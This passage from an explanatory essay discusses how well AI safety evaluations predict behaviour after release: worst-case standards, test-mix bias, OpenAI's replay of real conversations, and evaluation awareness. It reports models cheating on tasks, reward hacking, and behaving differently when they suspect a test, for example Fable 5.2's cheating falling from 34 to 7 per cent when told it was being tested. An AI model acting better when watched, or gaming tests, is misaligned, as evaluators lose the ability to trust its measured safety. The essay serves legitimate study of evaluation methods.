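The stories have to be checked too, because otherwise the procedure could reject a method over a failing case that cannot exist. One story involved a system that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level. Christiano realised that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer, so the story was impossible as he had told it. A version with a less detailed simulation still seemed plausible, and he kept that one.

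Even with the check, the standard may be too strict. The simplex method would have failed it because of slow cases that users hardly ever meet. Critics also object that the networks in the stories learn something unrealistically tidy, such as logical deduction from a list of axioms. Christiano replies that a safety technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. He concedes that "plausible story" is vaguer than a worst case in computer science, where one can write down the exact graph that makes an algorithm slow. He also thinks there may be an even chance that theory will yield no big insights and only experiments will matter, so he wants people to work on both theory and experiments.

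In the comments, one reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet you could make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up, because real designs aren't drawn at random. Another answered that this helps only if designers know what they are doing, and that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, whereas nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI.

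Shlegeris's distinction helps show where Christiano's standard is appropriate. In the camera example, the system itself searches through plans, so it doesn't help much that few of them involve tampering. If a failure instead depends on training happening to produce an unusual kind of network, an estimate of how often that happens would be more useful than a story showing that it could.

### Tests that differ from real use

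Even when nobody is searching for failures, an average failure rate can mislead if the test has a different mix of cases from real use. Suppose a model fails on 20 per cent of hard requests and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. On a test where half the requests are hard, it fails 10.5 per cent of the time. If only one real request in a hundred is hard, it fails 1.19 per cent of the time in use. Such a test can also rank two models in the wrong order if one does better on hard requests but worse on ordinary ones.

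Developers choose difficult test questions, so the results are little help in estimating how often a model will misbehave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried an alternative at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the share after release.

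This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although they were better where the changes were large. The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking, which occurred in 35.2 replies per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

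### Models that suspect a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Anthropic examined this in Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic did not report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

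Models can quickly gain the ability to recognise tests. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a test of behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with flawed scoring. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

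Evidence also comes from changing a model's internal states directly. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on an earlier Claude model, which misbehaved moderately more often when researchers suppressed one internal signal associated with being tested. Suppressing other such signals had much less effect.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. So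 a model's guess about what the testers want may affect its performance more than whether it suspects a test.

How far behaviour can differ between tests and use depends on how easy they are to tell apart. Suppose the best possible guesser sees an equal mix of test requests and real ones, and correctly identifies a share $a$ of them. If a model answers each request separately, its failure rates satisfy

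$$|f_{\text{test}}-f_{\text{use}}|\le 2a-1.$$

If the guesser is right 60 per cent of the time, the two rates can differ by up to 20 percentage points. We can rule out a difference of more than one in a million only if the guesser is right no more than 50.00005 per cent of the time. These are worst-case limits, and a model that ignores the clues will behave the same way in both settings.

It is difficult to find out whether a model ignores them. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any measure of a test's realism requires data from real use, which developers don't have before release. Replaying past conversations partly avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. But if 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still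 be as high as 3 in 100,000 (at 95 per cent confidence). Past conversations also can't include situations that no earlier model has been in, such as a new model's first opportunity to do serious damage.
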